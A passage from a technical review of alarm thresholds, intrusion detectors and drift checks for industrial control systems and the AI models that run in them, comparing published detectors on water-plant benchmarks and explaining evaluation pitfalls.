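Most of the false-alarm rates so far assume normally distributed noise. Conformal thresholding replaces this assumption with a calibration period. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard procedure. The engineer fits the model on one part of the normal data and computes scores for n readings from another part. A new reading with score s then gets a p-value:

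p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most α, the false positive rate that the operator accepts. This amounts to placing the threshold at a high quantile of the calibration scores. With 999 calibration scores and α = 0.001, the monitor raises an alarm only if the new score is higher than all of them.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. If the new reading is normal, its score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the highest. This holds for any distribution of scores. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee doesn't require a good model either. A monitor that gave the tank's readings random scores would meet it but couldn't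 detect faults.

A low α requires a lot of calibration data because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). The lowest false alarm rate the monitor can guarantee is therefore about one per calibration period. On the tank, α = 0.001 needs less than three hours of normal readings but allows nearly nine false alarms a day. To guarantee no more than one a month, the utility needs about a month of normal readings.

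The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration periods that might have occurred, as the definition in *Beyond Validity* (2026) makes explicit, but a plant has only one such period. With 999 independent scores and α = 0.001, about one plant in seven would have more than twice the guaranteed false-alarm rate. With 9,999 scores, about one in 200 would.

Future normal data must resemble the calibration data, and in industry this is the harder condition to meet. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives examples where it isn't met. In one, testing begins just after a rare heat spike, when the next day is likely to be hot too. In another, the calibration data come from a calm period and the errors later become more variable.

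Suppose the utility sets the tank's alarm threshold for α = 0.001 while the level has a standard deviation of 2.0 cm, and windier weather then raises the standard deviation to 2.5 cm. The threshold was 3.29 standard deviations from the mean and is now only 2.63. False alarms increase from nearly nine a day to 73, although nothing is wrong with the tank, the scheduler or the sensor.

The choice of score affects how closely a threshold keeps to its intended false-alarm rate on new data. Shi and colleagues applied two scoring rules to the same residuals from the HAI test plant and set both thresholds at the 99.5th percentile of normal data, which should give 0.5% false alarms. On the test data, one rule gave 0.51% and the other, a version of the Mahalanobis distance, gave 2.19%, over four times the intended rate. However, the second rule also caught far more of the attack steps.

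Koistinen and colleagues use α = 0.001 on readings ten seconds apart, which they equate to about one false alarm every three hours. They calibrate the increase in the score from one step to the next rather than the score itself, which makes the monitor better at detecting sudden changes but less sensitive to slow shifts. This is reasonable for detecting attacks but poor for detecting drift, because the score may rise gradually without ever increasing sharply.

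Some methods try to keep calibration conditions comparable to operating conditions. *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control* (2026) found that pooling time windows of different lengths for calibration made false alarms too frequent for some lengths and too rare for others. Calibrating each length separately fixed this. A tank operator could likewise calibrate separately for night filling and daytime use.

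Martinez Gil and colleagues give more weight to past errors from similar conditions. They build on an existing bound that also holds when the data are not exchangeable:

false positive rate ≤ α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

The weight wᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if the new score swapped places with calibration score i. For exchangeable data, every dᵢ is zero and the original guarantee holds. But even if every dᵢ is only 0.01, with equal weights, the guaranteed maximum false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Nobody knows the dᵢ in a real plant, so the bound is more useful for choosing weights than for guaranteeing operators a specific rate. Lower weights also reduce the effective number of calibration scores, which makes very low false-alarm rates harder to reach.

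Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems via Conformal Deep Autoencoder*, instead adjust the threshold over time and report that this improves control of false alarms in experiments. Any threshold that adapts to recent errors can also adapt to a fault, as the self-adjusting limit on the tank did.

### Residuals from physical laws

Engineers can also take the expected relation from physics. The volume balance that revealed the tank's hidden leak is an example, and Ahmed and Zhou (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*, derive the same relation from conservation of mass. Written for two successive readings, with Δt as the time between them in hours, the residual is:

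r = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ − (inflow − metered consumption) · Δt / 10

With the leak, this averages only −0.28 mm per reading, but over an hour it adds up to −10 cm. The noise in the level readings doesn't build up, because all but the first and last readings cancel in the sum. Flow-meter errors do build up, so a meter that reads 1% high at 20 cubic metres an hour adds an error of 2 cm every hour.

For this reason a physical residual needs a threshold too. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) set one by experiment for the tanks at SWaT. Nijsse and colleagues find the relations automatically by fitting changes in level to the plant's flow meter readings. A constant in each fitted equation absorbs sensor bias and unmetered losses, including any leak already present in the calibration data. They set the tolerance at 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the residual on normal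 data. Other equations check that a running pump delivers roughly its nominal flow and a stopped one delivers none. The checks are skipped while a pump or valve is switching.

Physical residuals can detect changes that a general learned model would miss. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) explain in *PIA* that learned detectors mostly capture the largest sources of variation, which in a water network are daily demand and pump switching. A moderate false reading is small by comparison. In the tank example, the leak is a quarter of a standard deviation of the inflow but four standard deviations of the difference between inflow and consumption. The Mahalanobis distance can also use the relation between inflow and consumption if the covariance estimate is good enough, but the mass balance gives that relation without having to estimate it from data.

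The drawback is the engineering work for each plant. *PIA* gives this work to a large language model, which proposes residuals from a description of the plant and tests them on normal data. Least squares estimates unknown constants such as tank areas, and the finished detector runs without the language model. The detector clearly outperformed six learned detectors on the simulated attacks in BATADAL. When the language model had to write the residuals from its knowledge of physics alone, without testing them on data, F1 fell by up to 0.28.

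Physical checks also require suitable meters and processes. On HAI, which includes a boiler and a steam turbine, Nijsse and colleagues' method found no pump-to-flow relations and only three weak balances.

A mass balance can reveal a leak or a false sensor reading, but not a bad decision by a drifting AI model. If the scheduler sends too much water into a sound tank, the level rises as the balance predicts, and the residual stays near zero. To detect the scheduler's error, a monitor needs a model, learned from data, of the usual inflow for that hour and demand, or of how much correction the backup control normally makes.

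### Network traffic

Some behaviour-based monitors watch the messages between controllers, sensors and workstations instead of the process itself. They follow the same steps from normal data to threshold. Koistinen and colleagues count the bytes and traffic records that each device sends and receives and the number of devices it communicates with. They also compute the entropy of its source ports, the numbered channels from which it sends:

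H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of traffic from port i. A device that always uses one port has an entropy of 0, while one that uses eight ports equally often has an entropy of 3 bits. The hour and the weekday are further inputs, because traffic follows daily and weekly routines.

Such a monitor can detect an unfamiliar computer contacting a pump controller before any water moves, and it might detect the transfer of a new version of the scheduler. A drifting scheduler is harder to detect this way because its commands keep their usual size, destination and timing, and only the flow values in them change. Koistinen and colleagues also tested features from the message contents, such as the average transmitted value, but they note that encryption often makes the contents unavailable.

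## Fixed limits and learned detectors tested on the same plants

Papers on learned detectors rarely show whether a simple limit would have done as well. *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026) surveyed 609 papers on detecting intrusions in industrial control systems. On average, a paper compared its method with 0.5 others.

In *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) reviewed 70 detectors, 63% of them neural networks, that researchers had tested on SWaT, WADI or HAI. They found no evaluation of plain range checks on their own, so they ran one.

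### Four range tests against published detectors

Their detector, SIMPLE, combines four tests, each applied to one signal at a time. The first checks that the value stays between a minimum and a maximum, and the second does the same for its slope. The third checks how long the signal keeps the same value, and the fourth checks how often each value occurs within a window about as long as one process cycle. The last two apply only to signals with at most ten distinct values, such as valve positions.

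Each test takes the minimum and maximum of normal data and doubles the range by extending it by half its width on either side. If the running example's tank normally swings between 2.4 and 3.6 m, the allowed range is 1.8 to 4.2 m, which is wider than the operator alarms at 2.0 and 4.0 m. If the level is steady, with normal readings between 2.92 and 3.08 m, the allowed range is 2.84 to 3.16 m. A scheduler that overfills the tank by 1 cubic metre an hour would then typically trip the test after a little over an hour, compared with ten hours for the 4.0 m alarm. The limits stay fixed in service, so they are static thresholds, but they come from data rather than a hazard analysis.

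The SWaT data contain 36 attacks. The value test alone found 23 of them, the slope test 25, and all four tests together 27. Twelve published detectors, whose papers list the attacks they caught, found 25 on average. The worst found 13 and the best 32, so the best neural networks caught more than SIMPLE. But seven of the twelve missed at least one of the attacks that all four range tests caught.

SIMPLE raised 23 false alarms on SWaT's four-day attack recording, or about six a day. The value test raised nine when run alone. For comparison, Wolsing and colleagues ran Seq2SeqNN, a neural network that predicts the next readings, and PASAD, which flags departures from each signal's recurring patterns. Seq2SeqNN raised 37 false alarms and found 26 attacks, while PASAD raised 14 and found 16.

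The range tests also worked on other plants. They detected 64% of the attacks on WADI, with nine false alarms, and 86% on HAI, with 26. On a fourth data set, from another water-distribution test plant, they detected only 22%, partly because some of the attacks were network scans that did not affect the process. The three complex methods tested there detected between 4% and 18%.

These results are less favourable to fixed limits than they look. Many of the SWaT attacks are crude and push a reading far outside its usual range, freeze it or make it jump. Wolsing and colleagues leave open whether the range tests are good enough or the attacks are too easy. They also left out seven of SWaT's 51 signals because these departed from the patterns in the training data. Other researchers do this too, but an operator setting limits on a working plant can't know in advance which signals will change.

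Results for the rival methods also depend on who sets them up. In 2022, Seq2SeqNN found 4% of the attacks on HAI, and TABOR, which combines a model of the plant's states with a range check, found 29% on WADI. In new runs published by largely the same team in 2025, Seq2SeqNN found 26% and TABOR found 57%.

### GeCo: equations found by search

The 2025 runs were part of a test of GeCo, a detector that looks at relations between signals. For each signal, as Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, explain, the software tries out equations that predict the next value from the current one and up to three other signals. It fits each equation by least squares and keeps the one with the smallest error. For a tank at SWaT it found:

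next level = 1.0 · level + 0.192 · inflow − 0.197 · outflow + 0.009

This is the volume balance from the running example, in the plant's own units, and no engineer had to write it down. GeCo then feeds the size of each prediction error into a cumulative sum:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + |xₜ − x̂ₜ| − δ)

The allowance δ is the mean error in training plus one standard deviation. An alarm sounds when C exceeds its highest value in training multiplied by a safety factor.

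The table shows the percentage of attacks each method found, followed by a slash and its number of false alarms. The Invariant method derives rules from data, such as "if the level is rising, the inlet valve must be open". The paper does not count an alarm within 60 seconds of an attack as false, so SIMPLE has fewer false alarms here than in the 2022 results.

| Method | SWaT | WADI | HAI | BATADAL |
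|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE (range tests) | 75% / 18 | 64% / 8 | 88% / 4 | 71% / 4 |
| GeCo | 86% / 4 | 79% / 0 | 90% / 8 | 100% / 0 |
| Invariant | 86% / 182 | 43% / 2 | 50% / 12 | 100% / 865 |
| Seq2SeqNN | 75% / 36 | 64% / 7 | 26% / 14 | 14% / 1 |
| TABOR | 56% / 27 | 57% / 3 | 46% / 4 | 14% / 2 |
| PASAD | 44% / 14 | 36% / 3 | 16% / 51 | 79% / 32 |

GeCo, a learned detector, found more attacks than the range tests on every plant and raised fewer false alarms on all but HAI. The other four learned detectors in the table rarely beat the range tests, and where they found more attacks, they raised many more false alarms.

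GeCo's advantage requires a long search. On a machine running 128 threads in parallel, the search took 15 hours for SWaT and 47 days for WADI, which has more than twice as many signals. Wolsing and colleagues also chose two settings separately for each of the four data sets. In a fifth test, on a simulated chemical process, GeCo used default settings and found all five attacks without a false alarm.

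The same paper tests rules written by people. It starts with 63 rules for SWaT from the plant's creators and earlier papers, such as the rule that water must flow when an inlet valve is open. It drops 14 as duplicates and 16 because they often raised false alarms. The remaining 33 found 53% of the attacks and raised three false alarms. These rules are probably the closest thing in the published tests to limits set by engineers. None of the comparisons above includes a plant's ordinary operator alarms.

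### PIA: equations written by a language model

PIA uses a large language model to search for physical relations. On BATADAL, the model receives a year of normal data, a description of the water network and four software tools. One tool fits a proposed residual on part of the normal data and measures how often it would raise false alarms on another part. It also shifts a signal by half a standard deviation to check whether the residual reacts. The finished detector contains about twenty equations and raises an alarm when any one of them is far enough from normal.

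With Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model, PIA reached an F1 score of 0.878 on the seven attacks in BATADAL's test period. The best of six other detectors, a PCA monitor, scored 0.504. The two had similar precision, 0.885 and 0.904, but PIA's recall was 0.874 and the PCA monitor's was 0.349. On BATADAL's earlier set of seven attacks, the F1 scores were 0.824 and 0.628.

The difference came mainly from attacks in which the intruder hid the effects by replaying old readings or shifting current ones. The six other detectors usually detected the start of such an attack but then stopped raising the alarm. On the four hidden attacks where the contrast was clearest, none of the six was in alarm for more than 36% of any attack, while PIA was in alarm for 82% to 99%. In one case, the replayed pressures at a pumping station no longer agreed with the live pressures at a neighbouring station on the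 same main. Most of the detectors easily caught two attacks in which the intruder openly switched on a reserve pump.

The plant description affected the F1 score far less than the tests on normal data did. When Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues withheld the description and replaced all signal names with meaningless labels, the score was still 0.858. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored higher without the description (0.842) than with it (0.731). This makes it less likely that the models were recalling what they had read about BATADAL, which has been public for years. The description mainly helped trace alarms to the right component. Opus did this for every attack it detected when it had the description, and for 71% of them when it didn't.

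The PIA paper compares PIA with six other detectors, but none is a plain range test. The GeCo paper includes one, called SIMPLE, which had an F1 score of 0.472 across all 14 BATADAL attacks, compared with 0.823 for GeCo. The two papers divide the data and set thresholds differently, so their results are only roughly comparable. They still suggest that range tests are not far behind the best conventional learned detector on this network, and that GeCo gets most of PIA's benefit without a language model. GeCo and PIA both test specific relations between signals, which seems to matter more than model complexity.

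### Three tests from Aachen

Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) at RWTH Aachen University aimed to cover both network traffic and the physical process with a single detector. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, reports three obstacles.

Their first approach needed discrete labels, so they divided continuous readings such as temperatures and levels into bins. They compared several ways of doing this, and the best one depended on the score used. For example, bins that each hold an equal share of the readings gave a precision of 0.71 but a recall that rounded to zero. They could compare the methods only because the benchmark data include labelled attacks, which a plant operator wouldn't have.

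They then had a large language model judge the SWaT readings directly, hoping to avoid such choices. Monitoring the whole plant required more than the 96 GB of graphics memory available. When they gave the model one stage of the plant at a time, it raised alarms almost constantly, except for a stage where the readings vary little. PIA also uses a language model on a water system, but only to write equations that anyone can test before using them. On this evidence, language models are better at designing detectors than at judging the readings themselves.

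In the third test, which involved no attack, Lenz and colleagues simulated an industrial network and replaced its cables with a wireless link, leaving the process unchanged. On one connection, messages arrived every 100 milliseconds on average in all conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.02 milliseconds by cable, 0.12 by a good wireless link and 0.67 by a disturbed one. If a monitor had learned three-sigma limits on the cable and the intervals were normally distributed, well over half the messages on the good wireless link would fall outside those limits, as would more than nine in ten on the disturbed one.

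### How published scores mislead

A detector's F1 score on SWaT depends heavily on a single attack. Wolsing reports that one long attack accounts for 63% of all attack readings. A detector that caught only this attack, from start to end and without false alarms, would have an F1 score of 0.77, while one that caught only the other 35 equally well would score 0.54. Seq2SeqNN found 75% of the attacks but missed the long one, and its F1 score is 0.175. SIMPLE's slope test found 25 attacks but scored 0.01 because it raises an alarm only at the moment a reading jumps. Accuracy, the share of all readings classified correctly, is even less useful. Only 12% of the readings belong to attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 0.88.

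Some papers avoid this dependence on coverage by using point adjustment. If a detector raises an alarm at any reading during an attack, point adjustment counts every reading in that attack as detected. This can give a useless detector a high score. Suppose a monitor on the tank raises alarms at random on 1% of readings. A one-hour leak spans 360 readings, so the probability of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁰, or 97%. If it raises one, point adjustment gives it a recall of 1.0. With 83 false positives over the rest of the day, its precision is 0.81 and its F1 score is 0.90. Without the adjustment, the F1 score would be about 0.02.

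Point adjustment also gives full credit for an alarm in the last minute of an attack. According to Wolsing, the original evaluation of Seq2SeqNN even accepted alarms up to 15 minutes after an attack had ended.

Counting whole attacks instead of readings is fairer, but it can give a high score to a detector that is always in alarm. Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection*, show this on ProvICS, a data set from a simulated chemical reactor with industrial controllers. One detector's alarms overlapped with 96.3% of the attacks, but it had raised only one or two long alarms per test, the longest lasting 3.8 hours and spanning several attacks. When Ozbek and colleagues allowed each alarm to count for only one attack, the share fell to 12.3%. They describe this rule as deliberately strict, and it may be too strict for an intrusion that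 lasts for hours, so reporting both figures is more informative than reporting either alone.

Researchers also commonly pick the threshold that gives the highest score on the test data. Plant operators can't do this because they have no labelled faults, and the practice hides the effects of drift. On the tank, windier weather raised false alarms from nearly nine a day to 73. A researcher who knows which test readings are normal can raise the threshold from 6.6 to 8.2 cm and report nine a day again, and the monitor would then appear unaffected by the weather in the published score.

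Thresholds can distort a comparison even when they are set fairly. The PIA paper applies the same threshold rule to all its detectors and sets the thresholds on normal data only. It also gives each detector's average precision, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds. On this measure the PCA monitor scores 0.713 and PIA 0.899, a much smaller gap than the one between their F1 scores. Part of the PCA monitor's poor result therefore comes from a threshold that was too high for these attacks. The GeCo paper maps how the score changes with the settings. On BATADAL the score stays high for safety factors from about one to four, so the exact choice matters little there.

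Researchers often test detectors trained on examples of attacks by splitting one recording at random into training and test data. Both parts then contain the same kinds of attack, and detection rates can exceed 99%. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, left one kind of attack out of the training data at a time. The detection rate for some of the omitted kinds dropped to between 3.2% and 14.7%. A model trained on examples of past faults may be just as poor at recognising a new kind.

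Detectors that learn only normal behaviour avoid that problem, but the way researchers collect the data can mislead them. In most benchmarks the normal data come from one recording and the attacks from another. If anything else differs between the two, such as the operating state or the network traffic, a detector can tell the recordings apart without recognising an attack.

Ozbek and colleagues tested for this by comparing the part of the ProvICS attack recording before the first attack with the normal recording. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen window from one group scores higher than one from the other, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors using data from the computers, the controllers and the network distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.944 to 0.998. For detectors using physical measurements, the AUC was 0.763 to 0.786.

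They then compared attack periods with quiet periods from the same recording. The AUC fell by between 0.149 and 0.535, depending on the type of data and the length of the window. It fell least for the physical measurements, which had looked weaker than the network data but were now the best of the four sources. Some of the decline may be genuine, because a quiet period after an attack can still contain its effects. In the HAI data the differences were much smaller, and for two of four attack files their direction depended on which normal recording served as the reference, so the size of the error has to be measured for each data set.

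The alarm rates were even more sensitive. Ozbek and colleagues set the threshold so that a detector combining all four sources would raise an alarm on 1.4% of normal windows. On the attack recording, the detector raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of the windows that contained no attack.

### What attacks can show about drift

The plant tests are most relevant to drift that breaks a relation between signals. A level sensor whose readings drift upward disagrees with the flow meters much as a sensor manipulated by an intruder would. In one of the attacks GeCo caught at SWaT, the intruder raised a tank's level reading by 1 mm every second.

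That is slow for an attack but very fast for drift. At 3.6 m an hour, it is 36 times as fast as the level rises when the running example's scheduler overfills the tank by 1 cubic metre an hour, and about 60,000 times as fast as a sensor that drifts by 1 cm a week.

GeCo's cumulative sum is also poorly suited to very slow changes, because it adds up the size of the errors and ignores their direction. The running example's leak stands out in a sum of signed errors because the noise cancels out, which doesn't happen when the signs are dropped. If GeCo had learned the tank's volume balance, the leak would increase the average size of its errors by about a thousandth of a millimetre, while GeCo would subtract an allowance of 40 mm at each step. It would almost certainly never detect the leak, despite its perfect record on BATADAL.

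A drifting AI model is even harder to detect, because its bad decisions, like the scheduler's, can leave the volume balance intact. The closest example is the BATADAL attack that PIA mostly missed, though it is only one case. The intruder altered a tank's level reading on its way to a controller, which then acted on the false reading, while the level reported to the operators stayed in its normal band. PIA was in alarm for only 19% of the attack and the PCA monitor for 23%, both around a single brief disturbance. PIA missed most of the attack even though four of its five runs included the controllers' switching rules among their equations, and an AI scheduler has no such written rules to check its decisions against.

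The benchmarks contain some real drift between recordings. For example, the seven SWaT signals that Wolsing and colleagues removed no longer behaved as they had in training. If they had been kept, alarms on those signals outside the attacks would have counted as false. In ProvICS, too, a detector scores worse if it responds to a changed operating state. Detectors that ignore lasting changes in the plant therefore do better on benchmarks built around attacks, but an operator looking for drift needs a detector that reports those changes. Recordings of the same plant from different years, which exist for SWaT, allow a closer test, but only of drift in the plant and its sensors. A test of model drift would need an AI model that makes decisions in the plant and a record of when those decisions began to get worse, and none of these data sets has either.

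## Checking the AI model itself for drift and for replacement

A monitor on the water and pumps can detect a bad scheduler only after its decisions have affected the process. Checks on the model itself can start earlier, because every forecast or command leaves a record of the model's inputs and outputs.

### Inputs, outputs, confidence and errors

An operator can log the inputs and the output of the tank's scheduler immediately. The error takes longer, because it depends on what the right inflow would have been. At the tank this takes an hour:

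correct inflow = actual inflow − 10 · (rise in level over the hour)

In other systems, the wait for true values can be much longer. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) deals with soft sensors, which are models that estimate quantities a plant doesn't measure continuously, such as concentration or yield. Their estimates can drift slowly after a change of feedstock, maintenance, sensor drift or a change in control policy, while still affecting control, alarms and production schedules. If a laboratory tests three samples a day, the operator can check the model against only three measurements a day. For some models, the true value is never known. For example, if a technician replaces a bearing because a model recommended it, nobody finds out whether the bearing would have failed.

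*Time to Retrain?* (2024) presents a drift detector, CDSeer, that needs few labelled examples. On a company's industrial data, its precision was 57.1% higher than that of the leading comparable method, and it used 99% fewer labelled examples. The data are proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat that test.

Some models also state their confidence, for example as a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. An operator can track the width of the range at once and later count how often the true value fell inside it. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, give the variance that one type of demand forecaster attaches to its forecasts:

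variance = σ² + f(x)ᵀ P f(x)

Here σ² is the ordinary noise, f(x) lists the effects that the model computes from its inputs, and P describes the uncertainty about the weight of each effect. Unusual inputs make f(x) large, which widens the range. But with fixed settings, the rule that updates P uses only the inputs, not the forecast errors. A scheduler built this way would widen its range in a heatwave but not when a pipe started to leak.

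### Three tests for shifted distributions

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one input at a time. It takes the share of values at or below x in the reference data, F_ref(x), and in the new data, F_new(x), and finds the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

With n new and m reference values, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m). Suppose the daily mean temperature in the scheduler's training summers averaged 18 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and an unusually hot month averages 24 °C. D is then about 0.55. With 30 daily values and a long reference record, the threshold is about 0.25, so the test raises an alarm.

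The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, sorts the values into bins and compares the share in each bin in the new data, aᵢ, with the reference share eᵢ:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

A bin that shrinks from 10% to 5% of the data adds 0.035 to the PSI. With ten bins that each hold a tenth of the reference temperatures, the hot month's distribution has a PSI of 2.0, ten times the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. An empty bin would make the logarithm infinite, so software usually substitutes a tiny share, which can inflate the PSI in small batches.

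Both tests can miss a change in how inputs relate to each other. Suppose a model uses two level sensors on a tank that swings between 2.4 and 3.6 m, and one of them starts to read 10 cm high. Each sensor's distribution hardly changes, but the pairs of readings no longer agree. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all inputs together. In the form that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use, it is:

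MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random records from the reference data, y and y′ are random new records, and k measures how similar two records are. If new records resemble reference records as much as each group resembles itself, the terms cancel and the result is zero. For sensor data, a common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2w²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the records move apart. The width w sets how quickly k falls. With w = 3 cm, the faulty pairs look clearly different from the old ones, but with w = 50 cm, a gap of 10 cm barely lowers k.

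Engineers can run the same tests on the model's outputs. A shift in outputs may be correct, for example when hot weather increases water use. But if the outputs shift while the distribution of the inputs stays the same, the model or the software around it has probably changed.

### When inputs and accuracy part ways

In the hot month, every input test on temperature raises an alarm, but a scheduler that has correctly learned how demand rises with temperature stays as accurate as before, so retraining would not improve it.

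The leak, by contrast, changes neither the scheduler's inputs nor its outputs, so D and the PSI stay near zero even though every scheduled inflow is now too low. The leak shows up only in the errors. In *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, a study of network attack detectors, Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) give this reason for calling concept drift both harder to observe and more damaging than a shift in inputs.

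### Tracking errors with ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a common detector for errors. It keeps a window of recent errors, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and tries every way of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. It raises an alarm if the two averages differ by more than

ε = √( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) / 2 )

where n is n₀ + n₁ and δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm at each step. It then drops the older part, so the new error level becomes its reference.

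Suppose the operator records a 1 for each hour in which the scheduler's inflow is wrong by more than half a cubic metre, and a 0 for every other hour. Normally 10% of hours get a 1, but after the leak starts about 95% do. With 30 days of earlier results and δ = 0.002, ADWIN needs about ten hours of new results to raise an alarm. If a milder fault raises the share to only 40%, it needs 90 hours, or nearly four days.

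ADWIN would take ten hours to detect the leak, the same time the falling level would take to trigger the fixed low-level alarm at 2.0 m. Its formula makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, which makes it slower. A cumulative sum of the signed hourly errors would detect the leak in two or three hours if the operator knows the usual spread of the errors. ADWIN is more useful than the level alarm at a tank where a backup controller hides the scheduler's mistakes, because the alarm there may never sound. For a soft sensor with three laboratory results a day, even ten results take more than three days to arrive.

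### Five detectors over 30 simulated days

Operators run drift tests every day on many inputs, so some alarms are likely to occur by chance. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how often this happens using the Adult Income data set, a standard benchmark of census records with 14 inputs, such as age, for about 30,000 people. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring by drawing a random batch of 50 to 500 records for each day, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Since the batches came from the reference data, every alarm was false.

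Besides KS, PSI and MMD, the study covers two other detectors. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) estimates the squared difference between the old and new probability densities, added up over all possible inputs. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones and, in this study, raises an alarm if the classifier's AUC is at least 0.6. The PSI used ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, and KS, MMD and LSDD used the 5% significance level.

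To test detection, Singh shifted the age input gradually over ten days, by up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. The table shows how many days out of 30 had a false alarm at each of three batch sizes. It also shows, for 200 records a day, the share of drift days with an alarm and the delay to the first alarm at the largest shift.

| Detector | False-alarm days, 50 records | False-alarm days, 100 records | False-alarm days, 200 records | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift | Days to first alarm, 20-year shift |
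|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% | 2.6 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% | 2.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% | 3.6 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | never |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% | 6.4 |

The PSI's false alarms at 50 records follow from its formula. Without drift, a PSI with B bins averages about (B − 1)/n for a batch of n records when the reference is large. For ten bins and 50 records that is 0.18, just below the threshold of 0.2, so with 14 inputs at least one will exceed the threshold nearly every day. At 100 records the same approximation predicts false alarms on about seven of the 30 days, far fewer than the 29 that Singh found. Bins containing few records may explain the gap. The false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.2 therefore depends on the batch size. With 300 or more records a day, the PSI raised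 almost no false alarms.

MMD had few false alarms but never detected the drift, even when ages had shifted by 20 years. Singh attributes this to the default kernel settings. Only one of the 14 inputs changed, and a similarity measure that covers all of them can miss such a change. KS tests each input separately and did best overall, but it took an average of 7.4 days to detect a five-year shift.

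Some of the false-alarm figures are doubtful. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction, which divides the alarm level by the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results list identical counts with and without it. They also give the corrected level as about 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. The KS counts, at 0.4 or fewer false-alarm days out of 30, are too low for 14 uncorrected tests, which would raise a false alarm on about 15 days if the tests were independent. Perhaps the software applied a correction in both runs. This doesn't affect the PSI result, because the PSI threshold doesn't use a significance level.

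Plant data would probably produce more false alarms than census records. Singh drew each day's records at random, so they were independent. At the tank, 200 successive sensor readings cover 33 minutes, during which the air temperature barely changes. A KS test would find that almost any such half hour differs from the past year. The AWS guidance *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends baselines that include peak and off-peak periods and seasonal variation. Even with such a baseline, a batch of neighbouring readings contains far less information than the same number of independent readings.

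The study tests whether detectors can detect that the people in the data are older. It also does not measure any model's accuracy, so it does not show whether the age change made any model worse.

### The arithmetic of many tests

A plant model may have 50 inputs. If an operator tests each one daily at the 1% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

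1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 144 days a year. Inputs in a plant usually move together, so false alarms bunch on fewer days. Their average number stays the same, at one every two days.

The Bonferroni correction sets the significance level for each of the 50 inputs at 0.01/50, or 0.0002, which limits false alarms to 1% of days whether or not the tests are independent. It reduces sensitivity only modestly. For a KS test on 200 independent readings against a large reference, the threshold for D rises from 0.115 to 0.152. A normally distributed input would then have to shift by 0.38 standard deviations, instead of 0.29, to reach the threshold, so a slow drift would take about a third longer to detect.

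An operator who monitors the model's error also has fewer things to test, because the error is a single series however many inputs the model has. A shift in an input that hardly affects the model's output is of little use as a warning.

### Has someone changed the model?

A changed model needs different checks, because an operator can compare the model with an approved copy instead of inferring a change from noisy data. The table shows which checks would reveal five events at the tank.

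| Event | File hash | Version log | Replay of stored inputs | Errors against true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters the model file | Yes | No | If it affects a stored input | If accuracy falls |
| The supplier installs a faulty update | Yes | Yes | If it affects a stored input | Once affected cases occur |
| Someone changes the software around the model | Only if the hash covers it | If someone records it | If it affects a stored input | If accuracy falls |
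| A supplier swaps a model that it hosts, without notice | No | No | Usually | If accuracy falls |
| A pipe below the tank starts to leak | No | No | No | Yes |

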